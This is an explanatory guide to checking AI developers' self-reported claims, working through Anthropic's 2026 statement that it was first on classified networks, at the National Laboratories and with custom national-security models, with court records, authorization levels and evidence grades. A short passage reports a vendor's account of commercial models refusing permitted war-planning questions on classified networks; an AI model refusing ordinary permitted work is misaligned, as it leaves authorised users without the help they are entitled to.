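# How to check AI companies' claims about their own safety record and national-security work

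## What AI developers report about themselves and what can count as proof

Companies that build advanced AI systems regularly publish claims about their own record, for example that the military relies on their models or that they turned down business on principle. A self-report is a statement that a company makes about its own conduct, products or finances before anyone else has checked it. The facts behind these statements are usually in private contracts, company accounts or classified computer networks that reporters and investors cannot inspect. Outsiders can still check self-reports to some extent, but how much they can check depends a lot on the type of claim.

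*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on 26 February 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, contains several kinds of claims in two paragraphs. Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that Anthropic was the first "frontier AI company" (a loose term for developers of the most capable general models) to deploy its models on the US government's classified networks, to deploy them at the National Laboratories, and to provide custom models to national security customers. He added that the Pentagon and other agencies had deployed Claude extensively for work such as intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He also wrote that Anthropic "chose to forgo several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party, shut down cyberattacks sponsored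 by the party that tried to abuse Claude, and argued for strong export controls on chips.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, presents the history of the contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as undisputed fact. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of defense work, or compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act.

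Amodei refused in the statement of the 26th, the government made the designation, and Anthropic sued in two courts. The California court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully. A federal appeals court in Washington then ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a designation under a different statute (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November 2026.

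Amodei wrote the two paragraphs a day before the deadline, about a customer that was threatening to call his company a danger to the country. He had good reason to show Anthropic's patriotic record at its best. That doesn't make any of it false, but any errors would probably favor Anthropic by giving earlier dates, larger sums or wider use.

### Kinds of claim

What would prove a claim depends on its kind, and the statement has examples of six.

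| Kind of claim | Example from Anthropic's statement | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated event | Anthropic provided custom models to national security customers | A contract, delivery record or authorization with a date on it |
| Amount of money | Cutting off firms with Chinese Communist Party links cost several hundred million dollars | Past sales to those firms, plus the method for estimating what they would have bought later |
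| Contract term | Pentagon contracts never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | The text of the contracts, including those with resellers |
| Security incident | Anthropic shut down state-sponsored cyberattacks | Account logs, or a victim or second investigator who saw the same attack |
| Comparison with rivals | Anthropic was first on classified networks | The same facts about every rival |
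| Promise | Claude will stay available to the military "for as long as required" | Later conduct |

A sentence often contains several kinds of claim. The revenue claim contains an event (Anthropic cut the firms off), a sum, and a motive, since Amodei presents the decision as contrary to the company's short-term interest. Confirming the event doesn't confirm the sum. No document can fully settle the motive, though an internal memo from before the decision would help. It helps to split such a sentence before checking it, because confirming the easiest part tends to make the rest seem more credible.

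Some of the wording can't be checked. "Extensively" doesn't specify how much an agency has to use Claude for the claim to be true. Lawyers use the term "puffery" for praise too vague to prove true or false.

### Claims to be first

A company's claim to be first is almost entirely about other companies. "A was the first company of type C to do D" means that A did D on some date *t* and that no other company of type C did D before *t*. A's own files can establish the date, but not what other companies were doing before it.

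This makes the claim far easier to refute than to confirm. One earlier deployment by a rival would refute it. Confirming it requires a complete search of rivals' deployments, which outsiders can't do on classified networks because a rival's earlier work may itself be secret. The most a checker can usually report in the company's favor is "no counterexample found", with a list of the places searched.

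The size of the search also depends on C and D, both of which are chosen by the company making the claim. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a War Department press release of 1 May 2026, lists Microsoft, Oracle, NVIDIA and Amazon Web Services among the world's leading "frontier artificial intelligence companies", alongside OpenAI and Google. By that usage, anyone checking Anthropic's claim also has to search Microsoft's history on classified networks. If C covers only companies whose main business is training leading models, Microsoft may be excluded, making the claim easier to sustain. D is just as flexible, because "deploy" can refer to several events that happen months apart. Distinguishing them takes some knowledge of how the government allows software onto a classified network.

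### Classification levels and authorization

US classification has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, in rising order of the damage that disclosure could do. Agencies keep Secret and Top Secret material on separate networks with no connection to the public internet. For cloud services the Pentagon has a further scale, the Impact Levels, which the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) maintains. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) has four of them:

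- Level 2 is for public information and other unclassified material of low sensitivity.
- Level 4 is for "controlled unclassified information", which agencies must protect even though it is not classified.
- Level 5 is for controlled information that needs more protection, and for unclassified national security systems.
- Level 6 (IL6) is for classified information, and it stops at Secret.

An IL6 service has to run on dedicated infrastructure. It connects only to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret network, according to Microsoft's customer guide *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*.

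Intelligence agencies approve cloud services for information classified above Secret, under Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503). The current version, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), is *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*. It replaced ODNI's 2015 version, *Intelligence Community Information Technology Systems Security Risk Management*, which had replaced the older term "certification and accreditation" with "security authorization". An "accredited" system in an old press release has therefore passed roughly the same step as an "authorized" system in a recent one.

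Companies and officials also talk about Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. DISA's guide has no such level. An earlier edition had a section on services above Level 6, but DISA removed it "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to its *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. If a company claims IL7 approval, it is more useful to ask which agency authorized the system and under what directive than to rely on the number.

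Authorization of a commercial service for Level 4 and above takes two steps. First, DISA assesses the service and grants it a provisional authorization, which means the service is secure enough to host information at that level. Then an official from the office that wants to use the service accepts the risk to that office's data by granting an authority to operate. DISA gives the provisional authorization to a specific service, never to the company that sells it, and a software product that runs on another company's authorized cloud still needs its own provisional authorization. The claim "Our company is authorized for Secret" is therefore malformed, and a checker needs to find out which service it refers to and whose cloud that service runs on.

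Anthropic received two government approvals that are easy to confuse, and neither proves that Claude ever ran on a classified network. The Pentagon's security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 the government authorized Claude for Impact Levels 4 and 5, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts. The clearance allows the company to support classified projects but doesn't approve any model. The authorization covers Claude, but only for unclassified work.

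Microsoft also makes a "first" claim, which can be partly checked against DISA's rules. Its customer guide calls Azure Government Secret the "first and only" classified cloud service with an IL6 authorization at high confidentiality and high integrity. Microsoft says IL6 goes up to moderate ratings, which would make a high rating a distinction. But DISA's 2025 guide made high confidentiality and integrity the baseline for Level 6, so "only" would stop being true if any rival earned an IL6 authorization under that rule. "First" could well remain true. The authorization letter should help to settle that, and Microsoft refers readers to DISA for a copy.

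### Announced, installed, authorized, used

A model's arrival on a classified network has at least four dates. Somebody announces it, engineers install it, officials authorize it, and people start using it for their work. The order varies. The announcement can come before the other three or long after them, and testers need the model running somewhere before officials give final approval.

The press release of May 2026 belongs to the announced stage. The War Department wrote that it had "entered into agreements" with eight companies, which "will provide resources to deploy" their products at IL6 and IL7. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight were already on contract and others were still finalizing the details, and the department gave no dates for availability. Yet the same article described the companies' AI as "now approved" for those networks. The reporter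 may have heard that from officials, but the release covers only agreements, so anyone who cited the article as proof of authorization might be overstating some companies' progress by a stage or two.

*Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025) illustrates the authorized stage. Phillips, a Microsoft vice president, reported that DISA had authorized Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, for IL6 in early February 2025. The service had also gained approval in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud, under ICD 503, earlier that year. The post appeared on 16 April, so a checker who dated the IL6 authorization by its announcement would be off by about two months, which can matter in a dispute over who came first. Phillips gave much less detail about actual use. He wrote that customers "can leverage" the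 service, and he named one early adopter, the defense software firm Palantir, in both the Secret and the Top Secret cloud.

The public probably cares most about how a model is used, and a developer is badly placed to report on that. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in evidence the government did not rebut, that once it hands the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. So when Amodei wrote that agencies used Claude for operational planning or cyber operations, he was presumably relying on what customers and partners had told the company. It is not clear that anyone outside the Pentagon learns much more. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) addresses whether the department tells Congress and the public how it uses these tools.

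### Grades of evidence

The grades run from weakest to strongest. The rank depends on how much the source stands to gain if people believe the claim, and how directly the source saw the facts or lets others see them.

1. The company's own word comes last because the company, though it knows the facts best, also has the most to gain. Repetition adds no weight. A day after Amodei's statement, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* repeated the claim about classified networks and added that the company had supported the military since June 2024. The date is useful, since it gives a checker something to refute, but the witness is the same.

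2. A partner's word is a little better. Microsoft has its own records and its own government customers to lose, so its claims about OpenAI's models have at least passed through a second organization. It also sells those models. Phillips twice calls DISA the "Defense Information Security Agency", a trivial slip, but it marks the difference between a vendor's paraphrase and the agency's own paper.

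3. A sworn statement may use the same words as a press release. What changes is that the signer risks a perjury charge, and that in a lawsuit the other side has both the motive and the chance to attack it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on such a declaration for the fact that US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The government left the point undisputed, which is weaker than saying that the judge verified it.

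4. A government record, such as a contract or an authorization letter, is stronger still if officials made it in the ordinary course of business, when they had no quarrel to win. Timing matters here. The four-page memo behind Anthropic's designation postdates two of the three government actions it was meant to justify, and the same court found very little in the file to support its concerns about "backdoors". (The appeals court in Washington later called the Pentagon's fear of manipulation reasonable.) It also matters whether a checker holds the record or only a description of it. For Claude's authorization at Impact Levels 4 and 5 the California court cites a declaration that Anthropic filed, so a reader of the order has a sworn statement about a government record.

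5. An admission by an opponent carries weight because people seldom concede a point that helps the other side unless they believe it. Its rank above a routine record is arguable. The case for it is that officials often fill their records with what the company told them, whereas an opponent has a motive to deny. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" three days before he declared the company a supply chain risk, though the remark comes from an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute. In May the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", which Breaking Defense took as a shot at Anthropic. That comes close to conceding that the Pentagon had depended on Claude. But Michael was promoting the Pentagon's agreements with other companies at the time, and the worse the old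 dependence sounded, the better those agreements looked.

6. An inspection by an outsider means that someone who doesn't work for the company has examined the model, the logs or the accounts directly. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model in this way before operational use, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the tests. The weight of an inspection depends on who chose the inspector and what the inspector could open. Knowing that a test took place is also a good deal less than knowing its result.

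7. A result that anyone can recompute requires no trust in the source. If a company publishes a test's questions, its model's answers and the scoring method, a skeptic can redo the scoring at home. Nothing in Amodei's two paragraphs reaches this grade, and little about classified work ever could.

Each grade applies to one claim at one stage. For example, a flawless authorization letter proves authorization but not use. If several sources with middling grades all trace back to one press release, they count as one source.

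Even so, self-reports are often true, and Anthropic's date of June 2024 has held up so far. In April 2026, three appeals judges refused the company's request to suspend its supply-chain risk designation and wrote in their order that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024. The passage appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The year matches the company's account, but the passage doesn't confirm the month, and the judges may have taken the year from Anthropic's own filings.

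For some claims, the company's own statement is almost the only evidence. Anthropic, for example, holds the logs of the accounts it closed, and only Anthropic knows how much it expected those customers to spend. In such cases it makes sense to attribute the claim to the company, keep its exact wording and date, and look at how much detail it contains. Details such as a month, a named partner, or a sum and how it was calculated give other people a way to prove the company wrong, so a company that was making things up would have some reason to avoid them.

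## Checking a claim to be first on classified networks

Anthropic's claim to have been first on classified networks is true on some fair readings and false on others. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "the first frontier AI company to deploy our models" there. The earliest date Anthropic gives for its own classified work is June 2024. Scale AI, which sells training data and AI software to developers and the military, had already announced a language model on a classified network in May 2023, and Microsoft had announced one, made by OpenAI, in May 2024.

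Whether either of them refutes the claim depends on what the words in Amodei's sentence cover. It is best to decide that before looking closely at the dates, because someone who already knows the dates can usually find a definition that gives the answer they want.

### What the words cover

"Frontier AI company" has no official definition, but Anthropic would have trouble arguing that the term excludes Microsoft. In a post on nuclear safeguards, Anthropic called the Frontier Model Forum "the industry body for frontier AI companies", and Microsoft co-founded that forum in 2023 with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The War Department's May 2026 list also includes Microsoft. Scale AI probably isn't a frontier AI company, since it mostly adapts models that other companies have trained.

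Resellers make a claim to be first harder to check, because AI developers have mostly relied on other companies to get their models onto classified networks. OpenAI's model arrived through Microsoft, and Claude's arrival depended on a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which ran the platforms hosting it (Fortune, 2026).

A strict reading of "our models" in Amodei's sentence helps Anthropic because it rules out both Microsoft and OpenAI. In May 2024 Microsoft deployed a model that OpenAI had trained, and OpenAI, as far as either company has said, did not deploy it. But if a model that arrives through a partner doesn't count, it is also hard to find any deployment by Anthropic on a classified network in 2024. According to the company's complaint against the government, reprinted in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's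 AI office came in 2025. Anthropic's claim holds only if "deploy" means something like "agree to supply one's own model, with or without a partner".

The claim covers all of the government's classified networks, which matters because the companies started with different agencies or at different classification levels. Scale's project was for the Army, probably at the Secret level, and Microsoft started at Top Secret. Anthropic was first listed in a catalogue for intelligence agencies, and its first known military deployment was at Secret.

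"Deploy" could also refer to any of several stages. No stage is the correct one, but the comparison has to use the same stage for every company. Comparing the day Claude went on sale to intelligence agencies with the day Microsoft announced its Top Secret authorization would put Anthropic almost seven months ahead, but that gap wouldn't show which company was first because the dates mark different stages.

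### The dated record

| Date | Event | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2023 | Scale AI announces a language model on a classified network for the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps | Announced |
| April 2024 | Energy Department specialists start testing Claude 3 Sonnet, at some point in a Top Secret environment | Used, but only for testing |
| 2 May 2024 | Microsoft switches on OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Top Secret cloud | Installed |
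| 26 June 2024 | Anthropic announces two Claude 3 models in Amazon's software catalogue for intelligence agencies | Offered for sale |
| 4 November 2024 | Scale AI demonstrates Defense Llama, built on Meta's Llama 3, and reports users on classified networks | Used |
| Early November 2024 | Claude becomes accessible in Palantir's IL6 environment | Installed, perhaps authorized |
| 13 January 2025 | AWS announces Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its Top Secret cloud | Authorized |
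| 16 January 2025 | Microsoft announces the Top Secret authorization of Azure OpenAI Service | Authorized |
| Early February 2025 | DISA authorizes Azure OpenAI Service at IL6 | Authorized |
| March 2025 | The Pentagon starts using Claude Gov, a version for national security users | Used |

Scale's announcement is the earliest by almost a year, but it has little detail. Intelligence Community News' *Scale AI deploying first LLM on a government classified network* carries the text, in which Scale says it "is deploying" the model as part of Donovan, a platform that helps military staff search and summarize orders and intelligence reports. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan of the corps welcomed the project in the same announcement, so there was a real customer. But Scale described the actual use in the future tense, writing that the platform "will be ingesting" more than 100,000 pages of live data and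 that the corps "will deploy" it for planning and intelligence work. None of this gives a date when soldiers could first use the model.

The announcement also leaves out who developed the model. The best clue is Scale AI's product page *Donovan*, which lists only one language model under partnerships, Command, from the Canadian developer Cohere. The page has no date, but it links to an article about "OpenAI's newest GPT-3 model", so it was probably written in 2023. It also lists SIPR, the Pentagon's Secret network, among the places where Donovan runs. The corps therefore most likely ran Command at the Secret level.

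That is still a guess. On the same page, Scale advertised that Donovan was not tied to any one model, and it named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies it worked with. If the corps ran an OpenAI or Anthropic model in 2023, the rest of the timeline would matter much less. Scale, Cohere or the corps could settle this by naming the model. If it was Command, Anthropic could reasonably reply that Cohere would not count under a definition of "frontier" that requires the most capable models of the time, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months earlier and Command was weaker.

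Microsoft's deployment is a more serious counterexample, because GPT-4 was among the best models in the world and the date it started running is known. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that the service went live on Thursday, 2 May, five days before Microsoft announced it. William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions, said it was "answering questions" on a network that only the US government could reach. About 10,000 people could in theory get access.

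In practice they had to wait, because the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit the service. Chappell declined to predict when they would finish, according to DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024). Accreditation took until January 2025, so although GPT-4 had been running inside a Top Secret cloud since May 2024, presumably hardly anyone in the government was using it for real work before then. Both dates come from Microsoft. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not immediately answer Manson's questions.

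Microsoft also claimed a first that day, when a senior executive said no "major" language model had previously operated fully cut off from the internet. Without the word "major", Scale's announcement the year before would have clearly undercut that claim. The word "frontier" protects Anthropic's claim from the same objection.

Anthropic's date of June 2024 seems to be based on a catalogue listing. On 26 June, Anthropic announced that Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet were available in the AWS Marketplace for the US Intelligence Community and in AWS GovCloud, a region for unclassified government work. The company didn't name a classified network, an agency that had bought the models, or an authorization.

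The catalogue itself points to a classified cloud. AWS (2024) described it as a place where intelligence agencies can find, test, buy and deploy software. AWS had extended it that January to the AWS Secret Region, which has no connection to outside networks. In an earlier launch post, AWS told software companies that their products must not call the public internet. Carahsoft's *Buying and Selling Software and Services for the Classified Cloud Environment* places the catalogue in the Secret region and in one of Amazon's Top Secret regions. So the listing very probably meant that agencies could get Claude in a classified region, though it is unclear which one.

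But making a program available doesn't mean anyone is using it. Anthropic also wrote in June that it had changed its contract terms so that selected agencies could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence. It evidently wanted such customers, but it didn't report having any. Even if we accept the June date, it is eight weeks after Microsoft switched on GPT-4.

A later press release casts some doubt on the June date. On 7 November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir reported that Claude had become accessible in Palantir's software earlier that month, in an environment with IL6 accreditation. Palantir's Shyam Sankar said his company was "the first industry partner to bring Claude models to classified environments". If he was right, AWS had not done so in the four months since the listing. But he may not have counted AWS, whose cloud runs Palantir's software, or he may have been exaggerating. In the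 same release, Anthropic's head of sales, Kate Earle Jensen, said only that Anthropic was "at the forefront" of this work. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* also dates Anthropic's clearance for the Pentagon's classified systems to late 2024.

One event might put Anthropic ahead of Microsoft. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic disclosed that nuclear specialists at the Energy Department had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April to see whether people could use it to help make nuclear weapons. The company told Axios it believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment.

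If the April tests took place in that environment, they began before Microsoft's model went live on 2 May. But the Axios report dates only the start of the testing, not Claude's arrival in the Top Secret environment, so the early tests could have happened somewhere less secure. Most people would probably also say that testing a model for dangerous knowledge doesn't count as deploying it. Still, someone who counts GPT-4 while it was waiting for accreditation should be willing to count a Claude model that government experts were actually using.

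### The missing authorization date

No public record gives the date on which an official authorized Claude for Secret or Top Secret information. Several documents are easy to mistake for such a record.

In the Palantir release, "accredited" describes Palantir's environment and Amazon SageMaker (the AWS service that runs the models), not Claude. A product needs its own provisional authorization even on an authorized cloud, so the environment's accreditation doesn't show that Claude was authorized. Officials may have treated Claude as a component of Palantir's product, so it might never have received a separate approval.

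The evidence for Top Secret is a little better. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes Bedrock, the service through which AWS offers various companies' models, as generally available in the Top Secret cloud "with authority to operate". AWS News Feed's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2025) dates that post to 13 January 2025. Officials had therefore authorized Bedrock by then, but they could have done so days or months earlier.

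Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025), dated 16 January, lists Azure OpenAI Service among 26 products newly authorized for Top Secret work under ICD 503, and refers to "today's authorizations". If the authorizations were granted that day, Claude was ahead of it by at least three days. But they may have been granted earlier, because Douglas Phillips, who signed the post, also signed one in April 2025 announcing an IL6 authorization that was already two months old.

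Approvals don't always come in order of sensitivity. Phillips reported that DISA approved Azure OpenAI Service for Impact Levels 4 and 5 in September 2024. Approval for Top Secret came next, then Secret. Claude was in Palantir's IL6 environment seven months before the government authorized it for Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025. Someone who found only the 2025 date might wrongly conclude that Claude couldn't have been on a classified network in 2024.

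A checker may need to look for more than one date, because AWS describes its Secret cloud as meeting both IL6 and ICD 503 requirements, which belong to different authorities. The records most likely to help are DISA's authorization letters for Palantir's environment and the approvals by the agencies that used Claude there. The date of an approval is much less sensitive than the work it covers, so a Freedom of Information Act request might have some chance of success. Anthropic, Palantir or AWS could also publish the date themselves.

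### Who was first on each reading

| What counts as first | Who was first | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Announcing any language model for a classified network | Scale AI, May 2023 | Good for the announcement, but Scale named neither the model nor a start date |
| Having a leading developer's model running there, whoever installed it | Microsoft with OpenAI's GPT-4, 2 May 2024 | Good, unless Claude was already in the Energy Department's Top Secret environment in April |
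| Having government staff use a leading developer's model there | Unclear: Anthropic, or Scale AI with Meta's Llama 3 | Both reported users by November 2024, without a start date on the classified network |
| Authorization for Secret | Probably Anthropic through Palantir, November 2024 | Moderate, because only the environment's accreditation is public |
| Authorization for Top Secret | Anthropic through AWS, by 13 January 2025 | Weak, because Microsoft announced its authorization three days later |
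| A leading developer agreeing to supply its own model for classified use | Anthropic, 2024 | Fairly good against OpenAI and Meta, little on Google |

Scale counts as first only if any language model qualifies. Microsoft, with OpenAI's model, counts as first if a leading model only has to be running on the network. Anthropic counts as first only under definitions that require either an official approval or a decision by the model's own developer.

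The reading about the developer's decision has the best support, some of it from a competitor. When OpenAI made its own agreement for classified work in February 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We have said no to previous deals in classified settings that Anthropic took" (quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*). Altman was conceding that Anthropic was there before OpenAI, at least if we count only each company's own contracts. But this was easy for him to admit, because people were accusing OpenAI of rushing into a deal with the military, and having refused earlier deals made the company look restrained. He also gave no dates.

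Events of 4 November 2024 also support the claim. On that day Meta announced that US defense and national security agencies could use its Llama models, and OpenAI unveiled a limited Pentagon partnership for unclassified systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users*. Anthropic had been offering Claude to intelligence agencies since June. The main gap in this comparison is Google, so confirming the claim would require looking into Google's classified work.

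A small change in definition would change the result in the Top Secret row. AWS launched Bedrock in its Top Secret cloud with two models, Claude and Amazon's own Titan Text Embedding, which converts text into numbers so that software can search it. The War Department counts AWS among the frontier AI companies, and by that definition Anthropic and Amazon arrived on the same day.

The factual background of Anthropic's March 2026 complaint, as reprinted in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, doesn't include the claim that Anthropic was the first frontier company on classified networks. The lawyers wrote instead that partnerships with other contractors since 2024 had "enabled the incorporation of Claude into the classified systems" of the Pentagon and other agencies. That claim is more modest and probably more accurate. The omission doesn't show that the lawyers doubted the larger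 claim, since they didn't need it to win the case.

An ordinary reader of Amodei's sentence would probably conclude that no leading AI model was on a classified network before Claude. That is probably false, because GPT-4 seems to have been on one already. A reporter could be fair to both companies by writing, "Anthropic appears to have been the first leading AI developer to supply its own models for classified use, through Amazon and Palantir. Microsoft had already installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in a Top Secret cloud, where it was awaiting approval."

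New evidence could still change the verdict. If the Energy Department confirmed that Claude was in its Top Secret environment in April 2024, Anthropic would have a good answer to Microsoft. Evidence that intelligence officers used GPT-4 during the months of testing would strengthen Microsoft's case. So would a statement from OpenAI that it had agreed to the deployment in advance, because then OpenAI would also have agreed to supply its own model through a partner, quite possibly before Anthropic did.

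### The National Laboratories

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic was the first to deploy its models at the National Laboratories, the Energy Department's 17 research centers. The laboratories do a lot of unclassified work, so this should be easier to check than a claim about classified networks, but the event he had in mind is hard to identify.

The best candidate is the nuclear testing that began in April 2024. The testers came from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. It oversees the laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia but is not a laboratory. Anthropic later wrote that NNSA staff had spent a year testing Claude models "in a secure environment", but did not say that the environment was at a laboratory.

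Eleven days after Amodei's statement, Anthropic made a narrower claim in court. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes the company as the "first frontier AI lab" to help the Energy Department evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment, which it did in 2024. The complaint says "evaluate" where Amodei said "deploy", and it names the Energy Department instead of the National Laboratories. It also adds the words "Top Secret", which exclude any rival that did similar work at a lower classification level.

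The lawyers may have narrowed the claim to suit the passage it appears in, which is about how far the government trusted Anthropic with secrets. A Top Secret evaluation was a better example there than a laboratory's software purchase. The narrower wording therefore doesn't show that they cut the claim down to what they could defend, even though lawyers who sign a complaint need a reasonable basis for the facts in it and a chief executive writing a blog post doesn't. The sentence also has no footnote, although the lawyers cited news articles for several claims nearby, so it still rests on Anthropic's word.

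OpenAI, the obvious rival, announced a research partnership with Los Alamos in July 2024 to study how its models could help people with biological laboratory work. In January 2025 it announced an agreement to run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. Anthropic's work with the NNSA started three months before the first announcement. Anthropic therefore has the earlier date if evaluation counts and if working with the NNSA counts as working with the laboratories.

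If "deploy" means giving a model to laboratory staff for their own research, the order may be different. In July 2025, about six months after OpenAI announced the Venado agreement, Anthropic reported that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory would make Claude available to more than 10,000 scientists, researchers and other staff. Anthropic described this as an expansion, so some staff must have had Claude earlier, and a checker needs their start date. OpenAI's announcement doesn't prove that a model was running in January 2025.

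The narrow claim in the complaint is plausible, because Microsoft's GPT-4 was in a different Top Secret environment and nobody seems to have reported an earlier evaluation of this kind with the Energy Department. Amodei's broader claim is unproven. Livermore and Los Alamos could settle much of it by disclosing when their staff first got access to each company's models. Unlike the intelligence agencies, they could probably do this for unclassified systems without revealing anything secret.

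### Custom models

The third claim is that Anthropic was the first to provide custom models for national security customers. These models are called Claude Gov. According to the complaint, Anthropic built them with feedback from national security agencies to improve how they handle classified material, work in critical languages and analyze cybersecurity data. They also refuse fewer requests than the commercial models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the Pentagon has used Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners since March 2025. The public learned of it about three months later, when Anthropic said that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" had already deployed the models, as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

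Scale AI demonstrated Defense Llama four months before March 2025. Scale built it from Llama 3, Meta's general model. It collected a large dataset of military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy for supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of good answers. It then used human feedback to adjust the tone, with examples based on the intelligence community's style guides.

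Defense Llama had much the same purpose as Claude Gov. Scale's Dan Tadross told DefenseScoop that ordinary models kept refusing questions about war planning, even on classified networks. He said an officer in an exercise who gets the answer "You should seek a diplomatic solution" will slam the laptop shut. In his demonstration, Defense Llama answered a question about which munition to use against a hardened building near civilians, while a commercial model apologized and declined.

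Tadross said that some combatant commands and other military groups were already using the model, though he wouldn't name the networks or the units. So the evidence for early use comes from the seller, as did most of the evidence for Claude Gov when it was announced. His account of the refusals also implies that ordinary language models were running on the Pentagon's classified networks before November 2024, which makes it more likely that Scale's 2023 project went further than the announcement.

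Scale might even claim an earlier date for custom models. In May 2023 it announced that Donovan used human feedback to "continuously fine-tune the technology" for the military's purposes. It is hard to give this announcement much weight without knowing whether the corps ever received a model trained this way.

Amodei's claim is true if "frontier AI company" applies to all three parts of his sentence, and grammatically it does. He wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to do one thing, "the first" to do another and "the first" to do a third. Scale isn't a frontier company in the usual sense, and Meta, which is, supplied a general model and left the customizing to Scale. A journalist who quotes only the last clause drops the qualifier and makes the claim false.

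Anthropic might have done earlier custom work that would make the question irrelevant, but there is little sign of it in the public record. The exceptions it announced in June 2024 changed what agencies could do with Claude under their contracts, not the model itself. Its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon's AI office came after Claude Gov and provided for a prototype designed specifically for the department, but only at a later stage. The complaint mentions "a custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks" without a date.

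When Microsoft installed GPT-4 in May 2024, Chappell told DefenseScoop that government users would be able to fine-tune the model and add their own data. That would have let agencies make their own custom models once they had permission to use the service, which is different from Microsoft providing a custom model. There is no public evidence that any agency made one before Anthropic delivered Claude Gov.

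## Finding confirmation that does not come from the company

Much of the evidence about who was first on classified networks came from companies with something to sell. Plenty of news articles, court papers and official remarks match Anthropic's account, but in many of them the information came directly or indirectly from Anthropic.

Circular reporting occurs when several sources appear to confirm a claim but all rely on the same original statement. It can happen without anyone being dishonest. A company publishes a claim, and a reporter repeats it with the words "the company said". A second reporter, who needs a sentence of background, repeats the claim without those words. The company's lawyers or supporters can then cite the second article as if a newspaper had established the claim as fact.

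Several reports that copy one press release are no stronger evidence than a single report. Suppose a source is four times as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false. Two sources that checked the claim independently multiply the odds that it is true by sixteen, but any number of sources that copied the same press release multiply them by only four.

### How the claim to be first changed in the retelling

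Amodei claimed that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on classified networks. TechRadar's *‘We cannot in good conscience accede to their request’* reported this as a claim to be the first AI company to deploy models "within US government networks". Dropping "frontier" and "classified" widens the claim to include Scale AI and many other companies, as well as every ordinary office system in the government. The article also turned Amodei's claim about custom models into a claim to be the first to deploy models for national security at all. Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, would refute that, since Google left the project before Anthropic existed. But TechRadar attributed all this to Amodei, so a careful reader could go back to his statement and see the difference.

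In *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label*, Allyn (2026) of NPR kept the claim's qualifiers but dropped its attribution, writing without a source that Anthropic was the first frontier lab whose AI officials could use on classified networks. In the next paragraph, he described Wall Street Journal reports that the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, and added that NPR had not independently confirmed them. Reporters tend to check disputed claims, and nobody in this conflict disputed that Anthropic came first.

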